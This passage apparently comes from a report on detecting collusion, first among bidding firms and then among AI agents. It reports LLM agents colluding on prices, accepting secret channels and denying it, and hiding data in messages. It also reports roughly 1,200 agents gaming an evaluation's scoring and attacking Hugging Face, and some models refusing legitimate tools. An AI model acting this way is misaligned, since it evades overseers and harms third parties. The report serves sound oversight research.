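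The cost depends heavily on a firm's size. If the 12 reviewers in the earlier example each cost £100,000 a year, the bank spends £1.2 million a year. Royal Bank of Canada's fine for its gilts chats was £34.2 million, so the reviewers would cover their cost if they reduced the chance of such a fine by about 3.5 percentage points a year. The CMA said the fines would have been substantially higher if the banks had not introduced extensive compliance measures. But it raised Royal Bank of Canada's fine well above the initial calculation, partly because it did not expect any compliance programme to remove the risk completely.

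A small firm with few contacts among its rivals may not be able to justify daily reviews. It can instead store all its business messages securely and open them only after a tip or another specific warning. This costs much less and exposes fewer private conversations, but it will rarely stop collusion early. In both chat-room cases, old messages became useful once someone told investigators where to look.

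## Looking for collusion in prices and bids

When firms hide their messages, a monitor can still check their bids with a screen, a statistical test that flags prices or bids that look more like collusion than competition. Because screens don't use messages, they can detect coordination that left none, including tacit collusion, but they cannot show whether the firms talked.

### Screens for a single auction

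When a buyer awards a contract to the lowest bidder, competing firms base their bids largely on their own costs. A cartel usually picks the winner first, and the other members submit cover bids, which are meant to lose while making the auction look competitive. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) describes Swiss construction cartels whose members brought draft bids to a meeting and used the average to set the winning and losing bids. Bids set this way tend to be closer together than bids based on separate costs.

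The usual measure of how close bids are is the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Bids of 100, 101, 102 and 103 have a mean of 101.5, and their squared differences from it add up to 5. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of bids, gives 1.67. The square root of that is 1.29, or 1.3% of the mean. For bids of 92, 100, 108 and 115, the same steps give 9.6%.

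Other screens look at particular gaps. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest bids as a share of the lowest. A second screen does the same for the two lowest bids, and a third divides the gap between the two lowest by the average gap between neighbouring losing bids:

| Bids | Variation | Spread | Gap between the two lowest | That gap relative to gaps between losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
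| 100, 101, 102, 103 | 1.3% | 3% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 92, 100, 108, 115 | 9.6% | 25% | 8.7% | 1.1 |
| 100, 105, 106, 107 | 3.0% | 7% | 5% | 5.0 |

A cartel might produce the third set if it kept its cover bids safely above the chosen winner's. This set stands out in the last column, though its bids vary more than those in the first set.

Neither 1.3% nor 9.6% proves anything alone. Four builders who buy asphalt from the same plant may honestly bid within 3% of each other, and a cartel can spread its cover bids as widely as it likes. What counts as low also depends on the market, as the median variation in five of the markets that Imhof and colleagues studied shows:

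| Market | Cartel auctions | Competitive auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss construction, market A | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Swiss construction, market B | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| Swiss construction, market C | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Swiss construction, market D | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Brazilian oil projects | 6.1% | 16.1% |

Collusion lowered the variation in bids in all five markets, but bids in a typical rigged auction in Brazil vary about as much as those in a typical honest auction in Swiss market A. In Swiss market C, bids in about a quarter of the cartel-period auctions varied by 9.7% or more, so bids of 92, 100, 108 and 115 would not have been a clear sign of honest bidding. An authority should therefore compare a market with its own past, or with similar regions, before setting a threshold.

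A sudden change in how much prices vary is more informative than low variation alone. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues found that when a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation rose by more than 200%. They then searched petrol prices in Louisville from 1996 to 2002 for areas where prices varied unusually little, and found none. Such a search can miss collusion that covers a whole city, because no area stands out.

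### Who wins, and who nearly wins

Cartels often share contracts by taking turns. If three competing firms have an equal chance of winning each auction, regardless of who won earlier ones, the chance that nine contracts rotate perfectly among them is about 1 in 3,300. But firms can also take turns without colluding. If each firm has one crew, and each contract keeps that crew busy during the next two auctions, only one firm is free to take each contract from the third auction on.

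The opposite pattern, in which the same firm keeps winning the same contract, also has innocent causes, such as a depot near the site or experience from earlier years. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, describe a way to separate these causes from collusion by looking only at auctions where the two lowest bids are almost equal. If the firms are competing, either could have won such a close auction, so narrow winners should be no more likely than narrow losers to be the incumbent, the firm that held the contract before.

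Dairies near Cincinnati, Ohio, failed this test. In the 1980s they rigged auctions for school milk contracts so that each kept its existing customers. Roughly 80% of narrow winners were incumbents, compared with about 20% of narrow losers. Elsewhere in Ohio, the figures were about 50% and 43%. For cartels that take turns winning, the same test compares how much work narrow winners and narrow losers have recently won.

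Repeated bidding can also help identify a winner the firms chose in advance. Some Japanese public buyers set a secret maximum price and ask for new bids if every first bid exceeds it. If the two lowest first bids are nearly tied and the firms are competing, the runner-up should bid lower than the leader in about half of the second rounds. Between 2003 and 2005, the firm with the lowest first bid stayed lowest more than 95% of the time, even after near-ties. The firms in second and third place swapped places about half the time. Cost differences cannot easily explain why only the lowest bidder kept its place so consistently.

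Authorities can also look for firms that bid often and rarely win. *Recurrent losers* (2026) uses a network approach to study such firms and the cover bids they may be submitting. But losing is weak evidence of collusion by itself. In the largely competitive road-maintenance market discussed below, 43 of 98 bidders never won a contract in nearly five years.

### Whether bids follow costs

A firm that bids seriously should bid lower when its costs are lower, whether or not it wins. Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, used this to test for collusion in auctions for state highway contracts. They estimated how measures of cost affect which firm bids lowest, and how the same measures affect the ranking of all the bids. Without collusion, the two estimates should agree.

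Costs helped explain the full ranking of bids from firms outside the cartel, but not the ranking of the cartel's higher bids, which suggests that those higher bids were never meant to win. This comparison relied on some firms having stayed out of the cartel.

In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) developed two tests that an authority can apply to each pair of firms. They tried the tests on contracts from 1994 to 1998 in Minnesota and the Dakotas for seal coating, a treatment that extends the life of a road.

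1. Divide each bid by the engineer's estimate of what the job should cost, so that large and small jobs are comparable.
2. Estimate how bids depend on what the firms know about each other's costs, such as distance from the site, how busy each firm is and its experience in the state.
3. Subtract the predicted bid from the actual one. The remainder should reflect only the firm's private information.
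4. Check whether two firms' remainders move together. If the firms compete, they should not.
5. Check whether the same costs affect different firms' bids in the same way. If a firm reacts less to one rival's costs than to another's, it may be going easy on that rival.

For the fourth step, with a correlation of *r* between the remainders in *n* shared auctions, the test statistic is

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) × √(*n* − 3).

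The test statistic falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance about 5% of the time. Two of the firms met in 67 auctions and had a correlation of −0.52, which gives a statistic of −4.7. When one bid unexpectedly high, the other tended to bid unexpectedly low, as they would if they were taking turns to submit cover bids.

Four of 23 pairs failed this test, when about one would be expected to fail by chance. Another pair failed the test in the fifth step. Three of these five pairs rarely met. The other two both included the market's largest firm, whose owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s.

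Bajari and Ye concluded that the market was probably competitive despite this apparent evidence of collusion. They calculated the profit margins that the bids implied with and without collusion, and asked two experienced owners of seal-coating businesses which margins were realistic. The competitive margins matched the owners' answers much better. This is useful evidence, although business owners may have reason to understate their industry's profits.

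The study also shows how easily missing information about costs can produce a false alarm. Many more pairs failed at first. The researchers described the pattern to contractors, who pointed out that firms bid lower in states whose rules they know. Adding firms' experience in each state to the second step removed many of the failures.

Even a complete record of one firm's bids can fail to reveal collusion. Suppose two firms each bid 100 half the time and 110 half the time, and the buyer pays the lower bid. If the firms choose independently, both bid 110 in a quarter of the auctions, and the buyer pays 102.5 on average. If they always choose the same bid, the buyer pays 105 on average, but each firm's own record looks the same. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a single bidder's history can detect this kind of coordination better than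 chance.

Testing pairs of bidders is harder than the formula suggests, because honest bidders often react to the same news. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a blockchain. In these auctions, a screen would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of between 0.50 and 0.81 to flag only 5% of honest pairs. Collecting more data did not lower that threshold. They also found that 23 operators used 40 bidding identities, so a monitor should establish who owns each identity before it tests pairs.

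### Programs trained on known cartels

Researchers can train a program on auctions from known cartels to weigh many screens together, instead of choosing one screen and a threshold. García Rodríguez and colleagues compared several such programs in 2022 and, according to Idowu and colleagues, found that the distribution of bids and the rotation of winners reliably separated collusive auctions from competitive ones.

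A program is less reliable when firms outside the cartel also bid. In 2019, Huber and Imhof reported 84% accuracy for cartels that included every bidder. When outsiders also bid, accuracy fell to between 61% and 77%. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) addressed this by calculating the screens for small groups of bids within each auction.

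For example, if three cartel members bid 100, 101 and 102 and an outsider bids 115, the standard deviation of all four bids is 6.7% of their mean, but for the cartel's three bids it is only 1%. This refinement raised accuracy by four or five percentage points. But an auction with ten bids contains 120 groups of three, and some will be close together by chance.

Programs are usually less accurate when moved to another country, too. Huber and Imhof (2021), in *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging*, trained a program on images of how firms' bids relate to each other. It classified 95% of cases correctly when trained and tested in the same country, and 84% when tested in a different one.

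Imhof and colleagues tried to improve this in 2025 by linking auctions that had mostly the same bidders and took place at about the same time, so that evidence from one auction affects how the program classifies the others. They trained it on all but one market and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 91% across eight Swiss and Japanese markets, compared with 76% for a program that used only the screens. With Brazil, Finland and Sweden included, it was 84%. The averages conceal large differences:

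| Market left out of training | Collusive auctions caught | Competitive auctions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Okinawa, market B | 166 of 168 | 5 of 114 |
| Switzerland, market A | 398 of 490 | 3 of 302 |
| Switzerland, market D | 167 of 172 | 23 of 38 |
| Finland | 132 of 161 | 98 of 310 |
| Brazil | 16 of 32 | 15 of 68 |
| Ohio school milk | 44 of 200 | 186 of 692 |

The program caught about the same share of collusive auctions in Finland as in Swiss market A, but it would be far less useful in Finland because it wrongly flagged a much larger share of honest auctions. If 50 of 1,000 auctions were rigged, it would catch 41 of them in either market. It would also flag about 300 honest auctions at the Finnish error rate, compared with about 9 at the Swiss rate.

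Swiss market D shows a drawback of linking auctions. The same few firms bid both during and outside the cartel period, so the program probably flagged some honest auctions because of the firms' past conduct. Former cartel members who now compete could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

In Ohio, the program flagged competitive auctions more often than rigged ones. Most of those auctions had only three bids, and some dairies may have chosen not to bid instead of submitting cover bids. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers did detect this cartel, so an authority should use more than one kind of screen.

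The 91% calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers tried more than thirty combinations of settings, with average accuracies from 79% to 91%, and reported the best in detail. An authority facing a new market would not know which settings work best there. The labels are also uncertain, because Japan's competition authority established collusion in only one of the four Okinawan markets. In the others, some auctions labelled competitive may have been rigged, which would make the program look less accurate than it is.

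More encouragingly, the program flagged only 78 of 1,245 California road contracts, in a market with no known cartel.

Researchers have also used the method outside construction. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) applied twelve screens to the prices at which power plants offered to start up. Most of the screens differed between collusive and competitive periods. The number of bids was of little use because the market's rules required qualified plants to take part.

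### How cartels can adapt

Once firms know that an authority looks for closely bunched bids, they can easily spread out their cover bids. A cartel that would have bid 100, 101, 102 and 103 can bid 100, 108, 116 and 124 instead. The coefficient of variation rises from 1.3% to 9.2%, and the chosen winner still gets the contract at 100.

A cartel can also defeat the tests of Bajari and Ye. If it includes every bidder, each firm can work out its competitive bid and add 10%. The bids then respond to costs as they would under competition, but the buyer pays 10% more. Bajari and Ye knew of no cartel that had deliberately passed both tests, but one that did would be hard to discover.

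Abrantes-Metz and colleagues therefore asked, in a presentation of their variance screen, that a screen be costly to avoid even when firms know about it. The Japanese test of repeated bids nearly meets this requirement. To pass the test, a cartel would have to let its chosen winner lose about half of the second rounds that follow a near-tie, which would mean giving up control over who gets the contract.

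The cartel could avoid near-ties by keeping the other bids well away from the winner's, but this leaves a different pattern to detect. Chassang and Kawai report that in Japanese auctions, losing bids very close to the winning bid are surprisingly rare. A competitive firm would not keep bidding this way, because a winner with no close rival could have asked for more and still won. Screening for both bunched bids and isolated winners therefore makes it harder for a cartel to avoid detection by adjusting its bids.

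Firms can escape all these tests by agreeing that some of them will not bid. In Sweden, some road builders paid others to stay out of the market. An authority can look for companies that request the tender documents but never bid, though many drop out because the job turns out not to suit them.

Keeping a screen's exact thresholds secret makes it harder for cartels to adapt, but also harder for outsiders to check the screen for errors. An authority could publish the method and error rates while withholding the thresholds. It can also run new tests on old auctions, since a cartel cannot change bids it has already submitted.

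### What an authority can do with a flag

An authority should first look for an innocent explanation, such as a shared supplier, a common owner, a legitimate joint bid or a mistake in the data. It can then check whether the pattern appears in other auctions with the same firms and ask people in the industry what might cause it. Bajari and Ye ruled out many false alarms with little effort by talking to contractors. To avoid alerting a cartel, the authority should ask about the market in general, without naming the firms it suspects.

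If the authority still suspects collusion, it may want to search the firms' offices for messages. Imhof and colleagues note that it needs grounds for suspecting particular firms, so a program that flags individual auctions is more useful than a test that detects a problem only in the market as a whole. Even a flag on an individual auction is often not enough. Chassang and Kawai explain that competition could also produce many of the patterns screens detect, and that the US Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* changed what plaintiffs must show before they can demand documents.

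Plaintiffs and defendants use screens in court, for example to argue over whether a case should go ahead or how much damage collusion caused (Abrantes-Metz and Bajari, 2012). A company can also screen its own bids when deciding whether to apply for leniency.

A public buyer can also change the auction, which does not require proof of guilt. Chassang and Kawai describe how some towns in Japan set a minimum price, below which no firm could bid. This limits how far a cartel can cut prices to punish a member that undercuts the chosen winner. After the towns did this, bids fell and more firms took part in auctions that were probably rigged. Chassang and Kawai recommend a minimum near the bottom of the range of past winning bids, because a higher one could raise prices by itself.

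In the other change, Japan's infrastructure ministry began to score proposals on quality as well as price. Cartel members could no longer be sure that their chosen bidder would win, and prices fell. In a competitive market, the same change should raise prices, so a false alarm is costly here too. A buyer can limit that cost by trying the new format in a random selection of the flagged auctions and comparing prices.

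A buyer can also hide the losing bids, which a cartel could use to catch members who cheat. But it should still give the competition authority a complete record, because the screens need those bids.

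## Limiting communication between AI agents

Screens can reveal collusion only after firms have set their prices. Someone who sets up a group of AI agents can act earlier, by deciding how the agents may communicate. Restricting communication is difficult because the agents usually have to work together. Suppose a software company uses one agent to write code and another to check it for security flaws. The checker has to read the code, but the writer should have no way to persuade it to overlook a flaw.

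### The channels agents share

Direct messages are the most obvious channel and the easiest to record. Agents may also communicate through shared memory, such as project notes that both can read and edit. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among agents, uses a shared board of this kind to observe what agents write to each other. Shared memory can help a monitor because it keeps the agents' messages in one place.

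Files and tools can carry messages too. The writer could address a comment in the code to the checker. If both agents use the same testing program, the writer could hide a request in the name of a test that appears in a shared log. Two agents can communicate through anything that one can change and the other can observe, even how full a disk is.

Visible actions are harder to restrict than messages because agents often need to see them. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a seller in a stalled market can lower its price by one cent to signal willingness to cooperate.

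Two agents that run on the same model tend to respond alike, so they may choose the same price or understand the same hint without having agreed on it. The shared model isn't strictly a channel, since it passes nothing between them. If one agent checks another's work and both use the same model, the checker may also miss the mistakes that the other tends to make, and this can look like collusion.

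### Ways to narrow the channels

The operator first decides which agents may connect. Ten agents that can all write to each other form 45 pairs, but if each may write only to a coordinator, there are ten links to watch. Two agents without a direct link can still communicate if both can write to a third agent that passes messages on, so the operator has to trace every route between them, including routes through files and tools.

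Fixed forms replace free text with choices from a list. The code checker, for example, might receive the code, the type of change and the part of the product it affects, with no space for the writer to argue that the code is safe.

Where agents need free text, a relay can rewrite each message before delivering it. An agent could hide information in its choice between "big", "large", "huge" and "vast", and a relay that replaces all four with "large" destroys that information. But the relay has to preserve the message's meaning, so an open proposal to raise prices will get through unless the relay also removes such content. Rewriting can also introduce errors, so agents should send figures through a form.

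If agents act in rounds, the operator can collect all their moves before revealing any. For example, three agents grading the same essay can submit their scores without seeing each other's. In a market, sellers could still react to each other's prices in the next round. The operator could make this harder by telling each seller only its own sales. A seller that lost customers then couldn't tell whether a rival had undercut it or demand had fallen, as in Green and Porter's model.

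Avoiding shared storage means giving each agent its own workspace, erasing it when the task ends, and letting agents read common resources but not change them. Otherwise an agent can read a note left by another agent that stopped long before it started.

An operator can also tighten these limits after detecting collusion. Idowu and colleagues suggest disabling channels, removing shared memory or revoking access to tools. In an experiment by Fonseca and Normann, people who had used chat kept colluding after losing it, so cutting off communication at that stage may come too late. But an operator can restart the agents without their notes, which no authority can do with a company's managers.

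A company can use the widest range of these options when it runs every agent itself. When several organisations bring agents to a shared marketplace, they have to agree on the rules, and on the open internet no central authority can impose any. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that each of these steps puts more controls beyond a single organisation's reach. A company whose agent deals with unfamiliar agents can still decide what its own agent may disclose and which messages it will accept.

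### How much a form can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a form has three fields with eight options each. An agent can fill it in 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 ways, and 512 is 2⁹, so each message carries at most 9 bits. A form whose fields have *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₖ options carries at most

log₂ *m*₁ + log₂ *m*₂ + … + log₂ *m*ₖ

bits.

An agent can hide information only in the choices that its task leaves open. Suppose a warehouse agent uses a form to tell a delivery agent the type of goods, the loading bay and the time slot. The order determines the goods and the bay, and the operator can check both. If any of eight time slots would do, the warehouse agent can hide 3 bits in its choice. If only two would work, it can hide 1 bit, and if it has to pick the earliest available slot, it can hide nothing. Fields that call for judgement, such as the severity of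 a security flaw, are harder to control because several answers may be defensible.

The bound doesn't include timing. An agent that can send a form in any minute of an hour can convey almost 6 more bits through its choice of minute. The operator can prevent this by requiring exactly one form per round and delivering it at a fixed time.

Whether 9 bits is too little depends on what the agents need to tell each other. They would need almost 900,000 forms to send a one-megabyte program. But a price in whole dollars between $80 and $100 takes fewer than 5 bits. With a single form, agents could also name any of the 493 markets in the FCC auction where bidders signalled through the digits of their bids. Forms therefore work well for stopping agents from sharing software or long documents, but do little to stop them from agreeing on a number.

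The agents also have to know what each option stands for. They could agree on a code in an earlier, unrestricted conversation, or perhaps arrive at the same code because they are copies of one model.

### Sellers with and without messages

Agrawal and colleagues tested what happens when sellers can write to each other. Five seller agents and five buyer agents, all based on GPT-4.1, traded lots of metal over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the researchers treated the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in ten others, sellers could not send messages. The researchers told agents to maximise profit but did not suggest colluding.

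Sellers that could exchange messages asked for more than $90 on average, and their asking prices moved closer together during the session. A language model that rated the sellers' private reasoning, without seeing their messages, also found more signs of coordination in this group. Sellers that could not exchange messages stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds.

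The prices buyers actually paid are weaker evidence. They averaged $90.52 with messages (95% confidence interval $88.06 to $92.87) and $87.71 without ($86.18 to $89.69). The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, according to a rough calculation from these intervals.

Messages did not raise the sellers' total profit either. It averaged $451 with messages and $613 without, though these intervals overlap too. Dividing each profit by the average margin over $80 suggests that the sellers made about 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. They apparently lost trades by holding out for high prices. By the same rough method, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 without messages to about $410 with them. A ban on messages could therefore help buyers a great deal even where collusion does not raise sellers' profits. Towards the end,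 the sellers who could communicate turned more of their high asking prices into profit, so they might have earned more than the others in a longer session.

*Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier simulation, found that collusion could emerge without messages. Two firms run by GPT-4 set prices for up to 1,200 rounds, and in some runs they could also hold a short conversation on any subject each round. According to Agrawal and colleagues, prices in that study settled higher when the firms could talk. The two experiments fit the earlier evidence on pricing algorithms, in that two sellers may be able to collude without messages while five have more difficulty.

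Agrawal and colleagues also tried mixing models. Average prices were $91.44 when all the sellers used GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 when three used GPT-4.1 and two used Claude. The mixed group's price is close to the average of the other two, so this is little evidence that mixing models disrupts collusion. An operator who wants low prices might do better to choose the model that sets lower prices.

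### Agents offered a secret channel

In the auctions, the researchers gave the sellers their channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) examined whether agents would accept a channel they could refuse without penalty. In two four-player games, they offered an agent a private line to one other player and described it as secret and unfair to the rest. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the channel opened only if the partner also agreed.

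Ten of the twelve models accepted the channel at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but they accepted 58% and 100% of the time, respectively, when the researchers called the channel private without mentioning unfairness. Four newer models followed the same pattern. Wording that raised ethical concerns reduced acceptance to 3% or less among the larger models.

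One objection is that accepting such an offer may be reasonable in a game, especially when the game's designer makes it. Zeng and Rudzicz tested a version that did not mention the designer. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, but most of the models that had accepted before still did so almost every time. They also removed the instruction to maximise points. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, while DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 68%. The designer's authority and the instruction to maximise points therefore explain some of the acceptances, but far from all.

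Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models play both games to see how agents used the channel. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. After the channel opened, the partners' rate of challenges fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 to about 32 points a game. Of the 1,869 messages they sent, 80% revealed the sender's cards and 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner. In the second game, Cleanup, players collect apples and clean a shared river. Players outside the alliance almost stopped scoring, while the partners continued to earn points.

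These results suggest that an operator should not rely on agents to turn down a channel, because whoever offers it can choose the wording. The operator should approve each tool before the agents can use it. Asking the agents afterwards whether they accepted an offer isn't reliable either, since some of the newer models denied accepting one when only their public report was visible.

Requiring both partners to agree blocked many alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the channel but often chose as its partner Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused, so only 30% of the alliances it sought formed. This is better evidence for mixing models than the auctions provide, but the protection could disappear if the invitation were worded neutrally.

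### Agents told that they are monitored

A warning takes almost no effort to issue, so it is an attractive alternative to removing communication channels. In some of their auctions, Agrawal and colleagues told the sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licences of those who colluded. A separate agent read the messages, and if it found clear collusion, it limited all the sellers to five characters per message for the rest of the session. In other sessions, a chief executive sent the sellers a message threatening to decommission agents that did not keep healthy profit margins.

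| Conditions for sellers who could send messages | Average price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, no pressure | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 |
| Warning and monitor | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 |
| Pressure for profit | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 |
| Both | $96.16 | $95.65 to $96.55 |

Monitoring lowered the average price by more than $4 without pressure, but made almost no difference with it. The chief executive's message also mentioned a score based on the average price of each seller's trades, however few it made. This would have given even a seller acting alone a reason to hold out for a high price, so $96.26 is not purely a measure of collusion. The comparison still shows that a firm's commercial instructions can cancel out a compliance warning.

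The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the limit on messages. The five-character limit was also weaker than it sounds. Computers can display roughly 150,000 different characters, so a five-character message can carry up to 86 bits, almost ten times as much as the form with three fields. A price such as "$95" takes only three characters.

An instruction not to collude is as easy to give as a warning, but it may achieve little. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, set prices for competing firms in a market much like the one Fish and colleagues used. The agents tended to collude tacitly even when instructed not to.

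Warnings and instructions may work mainly against open agreements. The auction sellers could stop writing to each other about prices, but the DeepSeek agents were colluding tacitly, so they had no such messages to stop sending. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different models, markets and wording.

The DeepSeek researchers conclude that companies should have to test an agent's behaviour in simulated markets before letting it set real prices. Real markets are more complicated than simulated ones, so an agent that passes may still collude in use, but operators have good reason not to deploy one that keeps prices high in the simulation. Idowu and colleagues describe another option, which is to penalise any pricing program whose price exceeds the market average. In a study of programs that learn by trial and error, collusion almost disappeared when this penalty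 was large.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

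This was collusion in the sense used so far. The agents should have worked independently, but they coordinated to improve their test results. This harmed Hugging Face, as well as OpenAI, which needed an accurate measurement.

Many of the agents faced tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face partly for clues about how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day, and their later work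 gained them nothing.

The board let agents divide the work. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that came from it, directly or through others. Some agents risked ruining their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the group's results. They also admit it is hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

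Messages changed what individual agents were willing to do. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Some agents refused to join the attack, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But among the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

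The evidence for these figures is good but not fully independent. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the messages and about 1,300 detailed records of agents' actions and reasoning. They could not read all of this material themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they state that they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

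In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these messages were, and testing resumed. OpenAI was also not running its usual monitoring of agents' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it made that estimate knowing what to look for, so the monitoring may work less well against a new kind of scheme.

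OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication had become more common while it trained a model involved in the incident. It believes the behaviour began as a side effect of other training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, closing one channel leaves the agents just as likely to look for another. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. A separate case may already have occurred. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The analysis is preliminary and includes no confirmation from OpenAI.

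In response, OpenAI is isolating agents more strictly and, according to its technical report, plans to run regular automated tests of that isolation. It now also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

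Ordinary instructions and safeguards may also matter a great deal. In OpenAI's own later test, adding the instructions and control software from the public version of ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Other operators can copy the simplest of these measures by giving every agent an acceptable way to report that it cannot do its task.

### What restriction costs

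OpenAI points out that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and it sells systems in which agents work together. The July incident was serious because the agents pooled their results, but doing so would be valuable in a legitimate project. Restrictions therefore do the least harm when agents act for rivals, who have little legitimate business to discuss, and the most when agents work on the same task.

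Suppose ten agents search 100 files for a security flaw, and each has time to read ten. If they can tell each other which files they have taken, they cover all 100. If they can't communicate and choose at random, each file has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of going unread. The operator can avoid this without any communication between the agents by assigning each one ten different files in advance.

Assigning work in advance is less effective when one agent's discovery changes what the others should do. An agent might find that the flaw is in a component all the files use. A form can include an option to stop the search, but its designer can't foresee every useful message. An "other" field would help, but it would again let agents send each other unrestricted messages unless a person or a relay reads each entry first.

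Agents trained to be suspicious may also refuse legitimate help. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered a strategic analysis tool that was openly available to every player on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B, which had refused the secret channel, always accepted this tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both, so its refusal of the secret channel doesn't show that it could tell them apart. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties for coordination can likewise make agents too cautious to cooperate when they should.

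An operator can measure how much a communication limit reduces agents' work before adopting it. *CollabSim* (2026) tests groups of agents on four kinds of task under different limits on message length or frequency. An operator who repeats this with its own tasks should record how much work the agents complete and how often they coordinate against the rules. If restricting messages to a form with three fields cuts forbidden coordination as much as a complete ban does, and the agents still finish nearly all their work, the ban isn't worth the additional lost work.

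## Detecting hidden coordination between AI agents

AI agents can follow every rule about who may write to whom and still coordinate secretly, because language models can hide information in ordinary text. An operator who suspects this needs tests that work without decoding the messages.

### The limit on reading messages

If agents hide information perfectly, a monitor that reads only their messages can do no better than guess. Suppose the monitor compares a message containing hidden information with an innocent one and has to pick the suspicious one. Its chance of being right, called the AUROC, is 50% if it guesses. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, sketches a proof that this chance is at most

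½ + √(ε/2),

where ε, the relative entropy, measures how much the two kinds of message differ statistically. If ε is 0.02, the monitor is right at most 60% of the time. If the hiding is perfect, ε is zero.

Small differences add up over a long conversation. If ε is 0.0002 per message, a monitor can judge a single message correctly at most 51% of the time. Over 100 messages, the total reaches 0.02 and the limit rises to 60%. An operator can therefore learn more from a pair's whole correspondence than from any one message when the agents hide information well but imperfectly.

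Hiding a message perfectly also requires the sender and receiver to share something the monitor lacks, such as a secret key, a private instruction or a convention. Erasing agents' notes between tasks makes such secrets harder to establish, though copies of the same model might still share a convention.

The limit applies only to detection by reading messages. Agents hide information to use it, so an operator can also watch what the receiver does, alter a message and see what changes, examine the models' internal states, or measure the results. Current models are also not very good at hiding information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz et al., 2026) calls these abilities nascent, and the tests of its method had to use simulated hidden reasoning.

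### Replacing the partner with a substitute

In October 2026, Denamganaï proposed a test based on how agents react to wording. If a message contains a code, the partner it is meant for should react to the exact words, while an uninvolved agent should react only to what they mean. The test has five steps:

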